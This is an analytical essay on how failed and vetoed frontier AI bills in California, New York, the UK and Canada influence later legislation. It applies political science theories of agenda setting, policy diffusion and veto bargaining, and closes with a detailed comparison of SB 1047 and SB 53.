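# How failed and vetoed AI bills shape later frontier AI governance

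## How AI bills fail, and which ones did

Since 2022, legislators in the United States, Britain and Canada have proposed laws on frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models, and on the few companies that build them. Most of these proposals have failed, at least in their original form. The best known is California's Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. SB 53 asks much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, but both include a size threshold, a compulsory safety plan and a planned public computing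 cluster called CalCompute. These provisions may have reached the law through the vetoed bill, or both bills may have drawn on older material. AI policy now has enough such cases to ask what failed bills pass on to later law, and how anyone could tell.

### How a bill fails

A veto is the most visible way for a bill to fail, and vetoes are common in California. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the about 1,200 bills that the legislature passed in 2024, according to the news site CalMatters (2024). Legislators have 60 calendar days, excluding joint recesses, to override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, under a rule printed in the California State Assembly's daily agenda (2024). SB 1047 had little chance of an override. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes for the bill in the 80-seat Assembly, six short of two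 thirds.

Many more bills stop in committee, where nobody has to vote against them. A chair can decline to schedule a hearing. California's appropriations committees place costly bills on a "suspense file" and decide them all in one sitting, often without giving reasons. SB 813, a 2025 California bill under which the state would have approved private bodies to vet AI systems, stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. The U.S. House sent the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, to two committees on the day it was introduced, 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracker's record of the bill, listed no further action by early September. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

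In Britain, the bills most likely to run out of time are private members' bills, which come from MPs or peers who are not ministers. Ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable and can carry their own bills over from one session to the next. *Private members' bills*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, explains that private members' bills cannot be carried over. An opponent can also use up the time for debating such a bill, because speeches on it have no time limit. By the guide's count, 110 of more than 2,500 private members' bills became law between 2010 and 2024, and only five of those 110 began in the Lords.

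Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has lost two AI bills because the parliamentary session ended before they could pass. He introduced the first, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in November 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023). It got further than most, and the Lords gave it a third reading on 10 May 2024, as recorded in *Third Reading* (2024) in Hansard, the official record of proceedings. Parliament dissolved for a general election later that month and the bill fell, as Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords* reports. Holmes introduced a bill of the same name on 4 March 2025. It had its first reading, a formality without debate, and UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists no later stage. The session closed on 29 April 2026, according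 to UK Parliament's *1st prorogation of the 59th Parliament*, and the bill lapsed because it could not be carried over to the next session.

Government bills can fail the same way. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger privacy bill that ministers introduced in 2022, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which formally ended its session.

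Some bills never enter the legislative process. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, reminded the government that it had committed itself in 2024 to binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but almost two years later no bill had appeared. In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko described a private member's bill that would have put the UK's AI Security Institute, the government unit that tests advanced models, on a statutory footing. The bill had failed to come up in the ballot, the lottery that decides which peers' bills go first. American legislators sometimes publish a discussion draft, a text for comment, before introducing a bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did so on 4 June 2026 with the Great American AI Act. Sponsors can also withdraw bills, but none of the bills discussed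 here ended that way.

Some AI bills, or parts of them, fall between passing and failing. Legislators can strip a provision from a bill that later becomes law. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). A governor can also sign a bill on condition that the legislature rewrites it, which New Yorkers call a chapter amendment. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, announced victory on 19 December 2025 in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). But Governor Kathy Hochul had attached a memorandum complaining of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity", and had already agreed changes with the legislature. She signed those changes on 27 March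 2026. They brought the act into line with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and replaced a good part of the text that the legislature first passed.

For these reasons, "failed" describes a bill's status on a given date, and sometimes means only that the bill has not passed yet. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after publishing their draft. In a British case unrelated to AI, a single MP, Christopher Chope, objected to a private member's bill in 2018 and blocked it. The bill would have banned upskirting, the taking of photographs under people's clothing. The government then brought in its own legislation, as the Institute for Government notes. UK Parliament's *Private Members' bills* explains that such bills may affect legislation indirectly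 by creating publicity, and some sponsors presumably count on that. When the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in September 2026, the government had already made clear that it would not support it, according to Figueiredo (2026), *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill was drafted by ControlAI, a campaign group that is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

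### What goes into a frontier AI law

Anyone drafting a frontier AI law has to decide whom it covers, which harms count, what the covered companies must do, and who enforces it.

AI bills usually set a compute threshold, which means they cover a model only if training it takes more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. In most of the US bills that number is 10^26. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of the minimum size, running at full capacity, would take about twelve days to reach 10^26. SB 1047 called a model above the threshold a "covered model" if it also cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 calls any model above the threshold a "frontier model", whatever its training cost, but most of the bill's duties fall only on developers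 with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

Counting operations is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But the figure is a poor guide to danger, and much of Newsom's case against SB 1047 in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) rests on that. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out just as dangerous, and that a law confined to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection is fair, and it applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models fell below the threshold in 2025, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. To address this, SB 53 provides for an annual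 report, starting in 2027, in which California's Department of Technology advises on whether to move the thresholds.

These bills address extreme harms. SB 1047's "critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. SB 53 sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition covers biased hiring software or deepfakes, which legislators address in separate and far more numerous bills. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 state AI bills in the 2025 sessions, including a dozen safety bills like SB 53 and 320 bills on deepfakes.

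The bills differ most in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, undergo a yearly outside audit and report safety incidents. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to check on customers buying enough of it to train a covered model. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents, but the law doesn't require audits. It also protects employee whistleblowers.

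California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations. New York gave both rulemaking and enforcement to its Department of Financial Services. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers would report to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would also license their outside auditors.

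Congress also has to choose whether state laws on the same subject survive. It can preempt them, meaning that federal law displaces them and they no longer have any force. States can do the same to local rules. SB 53, for example, overrides any city or county rule on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to Plural Policy (2025), another legislative tracker. A federal preemption bill can replace state rules with national ones, as in the Great American AI Act draft, or put nothing in their place, as in the 2025 moratorium.

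### The main bills

The table gives each bill's fate in order of first appearance.

| Bill | Where | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) | Canada | Introduced June 2022 as part of Bill C-27; lapsed at the prorogation of 6 January 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill (Lord Holmes) | UK | Passed the Lords 10 May 2024, fell at the dissolution that month; second attempt 4 March 2025, lapsed 29 April 2026 |
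| SB 1047 | California | Introduced 7 February 2024; Newsom vetoed it 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Newsom signed it 29 September 2025 |
| SB 813 | California | Stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee, 2025 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Hochul signed it 19 December 2025 and the agreed rewrite 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | US Congress | The Senate struck it from the budget bill 99–1, July 2025 |
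| SB 315 | Illinois | Governor JB Pritzker signed it 6 July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | US Congress | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | US Congress | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee as of September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Alex Sobel) | UK | Introduced 8 September 2026 without government support |

### Likeness and influence

Later bills can reuse a failed bill's definitions, such as the 10^26 line, its duties, or its framing of what the problem is and who should deal with it. SB 1047 and SB 53 both include a duty for developers to write and publish a safety plan, though the two bills give the plan different names. Both California bills also put responsibility on the companies that develop models, while most earlier state bills had focused on the businesses that use them. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he acknowledged that it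 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

None of these similarities proves that the earlier bill was the cause. President Biden's executive order on AI used the 10^26 figure in October 2023, more than three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so two later texts with the same number may simply share a source. CalCompute is better evidence because its name is distinctive and because SB 1047's description of it as "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" reappears in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Even so, CalCompute may have carried over because one senator was attached to the project, not because the vetoed bill changed other people's minds.

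The same announcement credits a different source for SB 53, an expert report that Newsom called for after the veto. Singer, a lead writer of the report, and Phillips-Robins note that the law itself cites the report's principles. If the report supplied the ideas, SB 1047 looks less important. But Newsom commissioned the report because of the fight over SB 1047, so the bill arguably helped bring about SB 53 whether or not any of its wording survived.

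The evidence of borrowing is stronger for some states than for others. For New York, it is very direct: a governor's memorandum and an agreed rewrite that moved the bill towards California's text, though that text was an enacted law. For Illinois, the GW Regulatory Studies Center infers from shared scope, definitions and core obligations that the three states' laws look "intentionally coordinated". They may be, but the same similarities would appear if the Illinois drafters had copied existing statutes, or if one advocacy group had offered similar text in all three capitals. Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence, such as a drafter's own account or a phrase with no older source.

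## What political science predicts about failed proposals

Political scientists studied how proposals fail and return long before the first frontier AI bills. They developed most of their theories to explain laws that passed, so applying them to failed bills requires some extrapolation, parts of which are untested.

### Waiting for a window

The best-known account comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who tried to explain in 1984 why a proposal can go nowhere for years and then suddenly pass. Kingdon thought that noticing a problem, developing solutions and choosing one happen in separate "streams", and can happen in any order. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains how the streams work.

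In the problem stream, officials decide which few of many possible problems to take seriously. An accident or scandal may draw their attention to one, though often only if it confirms a worry people already had, and their attention soon moves elsewhere.

Proposals develop in the policy stream, where researchers, legislative staff and interest groups draft, criticize and redraft ideas. This work takes longer than public attention lasts, so a solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes urgent. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know that a solution is available. The mere existence of a failed bill could therefore help keep officials' attention on its subject.

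In the politics stream, officials gain a motive to act, for example after an election or when they think the national mood has changed.

A major law becomes possible when, at the same time, officials are paying attention to a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and people with power want to adopt it. Kingdon called this moment a policy window. Most windows close before a law passes. The people who do get a law passed are often policy entrepreneurs, who already have a favorite proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

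Failed bills are part of what Kingdon called "softening up", the slow process by which specialists and legislators come to accept an idea. In an extract from his 1984 book on the University of Utah's page *Garbage Can*, he describes a long process in which "ideas are floated, bills introduced, speeches made", and drafters amend their proposals in response and float them again. He compared it to natural selection. Ideas meet and combine, and most of them fade. Cairney and Zahariadis list the conditions that the surviving ideas meet: the idea would work, it fits the specialists' values, its cost is tolerable, the public can accept it, and elected officials might be receptive. Worries about cost often lead to slimmed-down versions.

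If Kingdon was right, the successor to a failed bill should be narrower and cheaper than the original, and should omit whatever drew the most opposition. Parts of the original may also reappear separately in other legislators' bills, so tracing its influence means comparing bills clause by clause.

Softening up is hard to test because almost any outcome fits it. A failed bill that later passes can be taken as evidence that it softened up the legislature, and one that fails again as evidence that the softening is incomplete. Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether Kingdon's framework is more than a flexible metaphor. They cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, but think few stayed faithful to his concepts. A proper test would look for legislators who resisted a provision the first time and accepted it later without getting anything in exchange.

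Kingdon also left largely unexplained how a bill on the agenda becomes law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews later work that fills this gap. Herweg and colleagues, for example, split Kingdon's window in two. An agenda window produces a worked-out proposal, and supporters then need a decision window to get it adopted. Vetoes and party numbers matter in the decision window. A vetoed bill has therefore passed the first stage and failed at the second. Its sponsors start again with finished text and a record of votes, and mainly need a different bargain. The sponsor of a bill that died without a hearing has much less to build on. Other things being equal, then, vetoed bills should influence later policy more than bills that nobody debated.

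Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the attention of members of Congress when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics. If discussion of AI's dangers has as little effect as discussion of its ethics, which is uncertain, a failed bill could attract much public comment on AI's risks without increasing legislators' attention to them.

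### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then changes a lot at once, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. Choice (1993), reviewing their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, noted that a new consensus emerges rapidly once the old one gives way. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, attributes most of the pattern to institutional friction, the resistance that procedures add between what the public wants and what government does.

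Stability also depends on what Baumgartner and Jones call policy monopolies. Signé explains that in a monopoly, the same conditions control both how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. The definition matters because different views of an issue suggest different laws. Cairney and Zahariadis note that people have seen tobacco, for example, as a popular product that brings jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful one that adults are free to use, and as part of a public health "epidemic".

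Challengers who lose in one institution can take their case to another, a tactic known as venue shopping. Baumgartner and Jones attribute most of the action on tobacco to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted. Others copied those theories, and separate local decisions added up to national change.

On this view, most failed bills should have no effect on later law, because the policy monopoly that defeated them is still in place. When that monopoly breaks down, several governments may legislate within a short time, and the old bills will be available for them to use. It is then hard to show that an old bill influenced a new law, since lawmakers are all reading the same news and consulting the same experts.

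A failed bill might also help break the monopoly by changing how people see the issue. Legislators who had thought of AI models as software might start to discuss them as a hazard, like a chemical plant. The bill's influence would then appear in speeches and statements of purpose, even if later bills shared none of its clauses. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of smoking restrictions, offers some evidence that framings spread between states. It found that the prevalence of restrictions among the states connected to a given state predicted some of the frames people there used to describe them. But those connected states had adopted the policy, and a defeat may just as well spread the opponents' framing that regulation threatens innovation.

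### How a bill without results could spread

Research on policy diffusion, the influence of one government's choices on another's, gives more specific predictions. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tracked three kinds of antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities from 1975 to 2000 and found evidence of learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. All four mechanisms concern policies that a government had adopted. A bill that never took effect has no results, which changes how each mechanism could work.

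Of the ways policies spread, learning is weakened most when a proposal fails, because governments learn from whether a policy succeeded elsewhere. Shipan and Volden write that "policymakers cannot learn about policies that have not yet been tried". But they can still learn about the politics. Seljan and Weller (2011), in *Diffusion in Direct Democracy*, isolated this kind of learning by looking at proposals that voters rejected. They studied 61 state ballot proposals to limit taxes or spending from 1970 to 2006, of which 26 passed. States close to one where voters had rejected a limit were significantly less likely to propose their own. Because the rejected limits never took effect, these states can only have been reacting to what the votes showed about what voters would accept.

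This is unusually direct evidence that a failed proposal discourages other governments. That effect may not carry over to a bill that a legislature passed and a governor vetoed. Such a bill shows that majorities will vote for the idea, and the veto message lists what one executive disliked. Legislators elsewhere might sensibly drop those parts and keep the rest.

Competition works through money. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive to the next town. A bill that never takes effect drives nobody away, so it can create competitive pressure only through expectations. While the bill is pending, a company can threaten to move, and a neighboring state can hold back its own bill in the hope of attracting that company. Once the bill has failed, that pressure should mostly disappear. Governments sometimes also want to match each other's rules to spare businesses from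 having to follow several sets, but then they'll match a law in force rather than a failed bill.

Shipan and Volden distinguish learning, where governments respond to a policy's results, from imitation, where they care more about who acted than about what the policy did. In their data, smaller cities imitated the nearest bigger city, and the effect faded quickly. Legislators in smaller states could likewise copy a famous California bill without waiting to see whether it passes. Such copies should appear soon after the original, so imitation would not explain a close copy introduced three years later.

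Coercion requires legal power, which a failed bill lacks, but the threat of a bill may be enough to hold states back if Congress seems about to preempt them. Preemption can also be a reaction to other people's bills. When the tobacco industry was losing in the cities, it pressed for state laws that barred stricter local rules. These campaigns can backfire. Shipan and Volden note that North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before its preemption law took effect, and they adopted 89 new rules in that time, compared with 16 in all the years before.

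### Bargaining after a veto

A veto may not end the matter either. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* uses game theory and data on vetoes to analyze how US presidents win concessions from a hostile Congress. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives a small numerical example that applies equally well to a governor and an AI bill.

Suppose a line measures how strict the law on AI developers is. The status quo, no law, is at 0, and the legislature's ideal is at 1. The legislature doesn't know which of two kinds of governor it faces, a willing one whose ideal is 0.6 or a reluctant one whose ideal is 0.25. Everyone prefers laws closer to their own ideal, so a governor signs any bill that is at least as close to that ideal as the status quo is. The reluctant governor's ideal is 0.25 away from the status quo, so that governor would sign any bill up to 0.5. The willing governor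 would sign a bill at 1, because it is only 0.4 away from that governor's ideal, while the status quo is 0.6 away.

Suppose that the governor is in fact reluctant. The bargaining then goes as follows:

1. The legislature passes a bill at 1.
2. The governor, who is 0.75 away from the bill and 0.25 away from the status quo, vetoes it.
3. The legislature concludes that it is dealing with a reluctant governor, because a willing one would have signed.
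4. It passes a second bill at 0.5. This is no worse for the governor than having no law, and in the model a governor who is indifferent signs.

The legislature could have offered 0.5 at the start. By asking for 1, it bets that the governor is willing and risks ending up with nothing, because after a veto time may run out or a more urgent subject may come up. If π is the probability that the governor is reluctant and ρ is the probability that bargaining breaks down after a veto, then opening at 1 leaves the legislature at an average distance of π[(1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × 1], or π(1 + ρ)/2, from the law it wants. Opening at 0.5 leaves it at a distance of 0.5 for certain. The strict first bill is therefore worth trying when π ≤ 1/(1 + ρ). With ρ at 0.6, the legislature should try it if it thinks the chance of a reluctant governor is 62.5% or less. If ρ were any lower, a willing governor would do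 better to bluff by vetoing the first bill too and hold out for the second.

In this model, the vetoed bill only reveals where the governor stands. A legislature that already knew would have offered 0.5 at once and got the same law sooner. So a law that follows a veto and contains obvious concessions shows that the two sides bargained, but the failed bill may have changed little except the law's date. Softening up would instead move the governor's ideal, say from 0.25 to 0.4, and the second bill could then go as high as 0.8. Cameron's model holds these preferences fixed, while Kingdon's account allows them to shift.

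The presidential record fits the model fairly well. Congress made some concession in 80% of the vetoed bills that it passed again, according to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a reader's notes on *Veto Bargaining*. Cameron writes in *The Presidential Veto* that Congress tries again mostly with the most consequential bills, and that a veto generally kills lesser ones. Cameron and McCarty also expect smaller concessions on important bills, because powerful backers can keep them on the agenda.

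Some vetoes are blame-game vetoes, in which legislators pass a bill because they want voters to see the executive reject it. Cameron's typical signs of one are a high-profile bill just before a presidential election, divided party control and a narrow party-line vote. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour reasoned that uncertainty about the president cannot explain a veto that everyone could see coming when the bill passed. Cameron and McCarty report that most of the vetoes in Gilmour's study were foreseeable from news coverage. A blame-game bill is not a serious first offer and is little guide to any later law. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 doesn't look like a blame-game veto, since his own party controlled the legislature.

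Applying the model outside Washington requires care. Cameron and McCarty noted in 2004 that most of the evidence came from US national government since the Second World War and that the fifty states could provide much more. The model also treats policy as a position on a single line, but the sponsor of an AI bill can drop outside audits and strengthen whistleblower protection in the same draft. It has little bearing on private members' bills that run out of time at Westminster, because nobody has rejected an offer.

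### Rival explanations

Similar bills may share a common source that is hard to spot, as Biden's executive order may be for the 10^26 threshold. In *Understanding State Lawmaking*, Stramp (2014) compared the text of bills from all fifty states and chose as a test case a provision for transferring guardianship when a person moves between states. More than a dozen states had considered nearly the same text, and nine had adopted it. The policy seemed to be spreading from state to state, but Stramp searched online and found that the text came from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt. In *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, Garrett and Jansa (2015) found that model bills from interest groups played a central part in spreading laws on self-defense and on insurance coverage of abortion. Companies can also be a source. Signé cites Khanal and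 colleagues, who call big technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they help to choose the problems, supply the solutions and lobby for them.

Legislators may also reach the same answer independently. Volden, Ting and Carpenter argued that states can adopt the same policy without learning from one another, because they face similar pressures at home. Seljan and Weller took this criticism as their starting point. Two drafters who want to cover only the largest AI developers will each need some measure of size, and there are not many to choose from.

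The later bill often has the same author as the failed one. Stramp observes that legislators introduce ideas repeatedly, with small changes, before they become law. In Stramp's data, Mississippi looked like a surprisingly popular source of ideas for other states, probably in part because its legislators reintroduced the same bills every year. When a sponsor succeeds after earlier failures, the text shared between the failed bill and the law may reflect only the sponsor's persistence, as may be the case with Wiener and CalCompute.

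Backlash differs from the other rival explanations because the failed bill does have an effect, but the opposite of the one its sponsors wanted. A first bill that frightens an industry can mobilize it to secure a weak law, or a law that blocks stricter rules elsewhere. A weak law may in turn remove the demand for a stronger one. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden (2006) asked whether local smoking rules made state action more likely (a snowball effect) or less likely (a pressure valve effect). The same question applies to a modest AI law passed after an ambitious bill has failed. A search for shared wording alone will miss backlash, since the failed bill may be the reason the later law is different.

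### A test for influence

A claim that a failed bill influenced a later law is convincing to the extent that it meets five conditions.

1. The failed bill came first. The date to compare it with is when drafters began work on the later text, which may be well before they introduced it. Timing can rule influence out. It can't do much to establish influence, because plenty of other texts also came first.

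2. The wording or design is distinctive. Two drafters are unlikely to invent the same odd name or the same peculiar list of exceptions. A general duty to manage risk could come from anywhere. Distinctive wording is good evidence that two texts are connected, but it leaves open whether one drew on the other or both drew on something older. Its absence proves little, because influence on framing and backlash need not leave any shared words, and neither need a concession.

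3. The people who drafted or negotiated the law name the failed bill. Their testimony can show the route that an idea took, which a comparison of texts cannot. It is also self-interested. Sponsors like to claim credit for a law, and a governor who vetoed the first bill has reasons to credit something else. An admission from an opponent is worth more.

4. No common source explains the likeness. Candidates include executive orders, expert reports, model bills and companies' own policies. Failure to find one is only as persuasive as the search was thorough, and Stramp doubts that even a longer run of state bills would reveal where most ideas began. Finding one weakens the case without destroying it, since the later drafters may have met the older idea through the failed bill.

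5. The result would probably have been different without the failed bill. It matters what kind of difference is meant, because a state might have passed no law, or a later, weaker or differently worded one. Nobody can observe this directly. The available evidence is indirect, such as drafts that predate the failed bill or the choices of similar states that never had one. Even a law copied word for word from a failed bill may owe it little, if the legislature was about to pass something much the same.

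## What the California and New York records show

California's frontier AI legislation starts with SB 294, which Wiener released in September 2023. It was an intent bill, meaning it stated what the legislature planned to do later and imposed no duties. Wiener introduced SB 1047 the following February. California's plan to regulate frontier models therefore slightly predates Biden's executive order of October 2023.

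### SB 1047 before the veto

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to FastDemocracy's log, and opposition grew over the same months. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Three Assembly committees then approved it by 8–0 in June, 9–1 in early July and 11–3 in mid-August. When the bill returned to the Senate at the end of August, nine senators voted against it. The number of votes in favor had barely fallen, though, so most of the nine may not have voted in May.

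The June 2024 version of the bill was the stricter one. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors, charged fees and, from 2027, updated the compute threshold. Staff called the risk assessments and the ban on using very dangerous models "the bare minimum that Californians should expect". They also noted that the bill was aimed at models so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

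In August, legislators dropped the Division and gave its main tasks to a Board of Frontier Models. Engadget describes this change in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. The bill Newsom received was therefore already a compromise, but more legislators opposed it than had opposed the stricter versions.

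Published counts of the final votes differ. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists the Assembly vote on 28 August as 48 to 16. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and Bloomberg Law reported 41 to 7 in *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024). The latter two counts are probably early tallies, because 41 is a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly and members may change their votes afterwards, as the Journal shows several doing on other bills that day. For the Senate's final vote on 29 August, Bloomberg Law and Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both reported 29 to 9. The legislature's action log, which FastDemocracy reproduces, lists 30 to 9.

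Seven of the 16 Assembly members who voted no were Democrats, like Newsom, which is further evidence that the veto was not a blame game between parties.

Newsom's veto message is best known for its objection to regulating models by size and cost, but he also complained that SB 1047 ignored how people use a model, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He said the bill would therefore have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also wanted rules that could adapt to a fast-moving technology, and thought the bill lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

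In his veto message, Newsom did not object to the bill's outside audits, shutdown requirement or fines. He called for "severe consequences for bad actors" and rejected two arguments that opponents of state regulation often make: that there is no problem to solve, and that California has no role in addressing risks to national security. A second bill based on this message alone would have kept strong penalties and sought a way to cover small models, but Wiener's second bill did neither.

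### The working group and SB 53

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it, while its author is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. On the day of the veto, they promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working for AI safety legislation. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project.

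Newsom, meanwhile, convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Wiener and anyone else could then check a new bill against a report the governor had requested.

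The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 11 September, goes through the bill part by part and quotes the report's advice on each. The table draws on that analysis and on the passages of the report that opponents quoted to the committee.

| What the report advised | Did SB 53 follow? | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose risks and how they reduce them | Yes | Large developers publish a frontier AI framework, and a report with each new model |
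| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Yes | Developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public may |
| Concentrate on risks that go beyond those of older technology | Mostly | Covers expert-level help with weapons, crimes committed without human oversight, and loss of control; excludes information that is already public |
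| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Partly | Protects employees who assess or manage safety risks, but not contractors |
| Oversee models that developers use only internally | Partly | Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, which keeps them confidential |
| Provide a way to update thresholds, or to change what they measure | Partly | The Department of Technology recommends changes, and only the Legislature can make them |
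| Encourage independent evaluation | Hardly | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any |
| Be wary of thresholds based on the size of the developer | No | Most duties depend on revenue above $500 million |

The report's case for disclosure relies on the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, and the working group argued that AI developers likewise know more about their products' dangers than outsiders do. If so, requiring companies to publish their own assessments is a sensible start, but the public still depends on what the companies write. Independent evaluation was meant to address this, but legislators removed SB 53's compulsory audits, which would have started in 2030, in amendments dated 5 September.

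Those amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee's staff pointed out that this leaves outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack models in search of flaws) unprotected by the bill. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident, so the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

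Staff analyzed the new text within six days and warned that some of the groups they listed as supporters or opponents might not have had time to reconsider their positions. The analysis also lists the Senate's 37–0 vote, which was on an earlier version. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, 18 days after the hearing.

### Did SB 53 answer the veto?

SB 53 does not address Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, because it keeps the same compute threshold. Both bills leave out developers of small, specialized models, even if those models are dangerous.

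As SB 53 advanced, the legislature in one respect moved further from addressing the objection that SB 1047 missed smaller models. An earlier version of SB 53 covered some foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks) below the compute threshold. The September amendments removed them, and Newsom signed the bill without them. It is hard to believe that he would have signed SB 1047 if only it had covered smaller models.

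SB 53 also fails to address Newsom's complaint about context, because its duties do not depend on what people use a model for. It is arguably less adaptable than SB 1047. The Board of Frontier Models could have changed SB 1047's compute threshold by regulation, and an early version of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general, but under the final text state officials can only advise. The working group supplied the evidence and expert analysis that Newsom had asked for, but the legislature disregarded the group's warning about thresholds based on a company's size.

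In a letter to the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said they had made the same argument about small developers against SB 1047, and they quoted the report in support. They also called the $1 million fine excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The argument about small models can be sincere and still be useful mainly as a reason to oppose a bill. Taken literally, it is a case for a wider law, which would have drawn more opposition.

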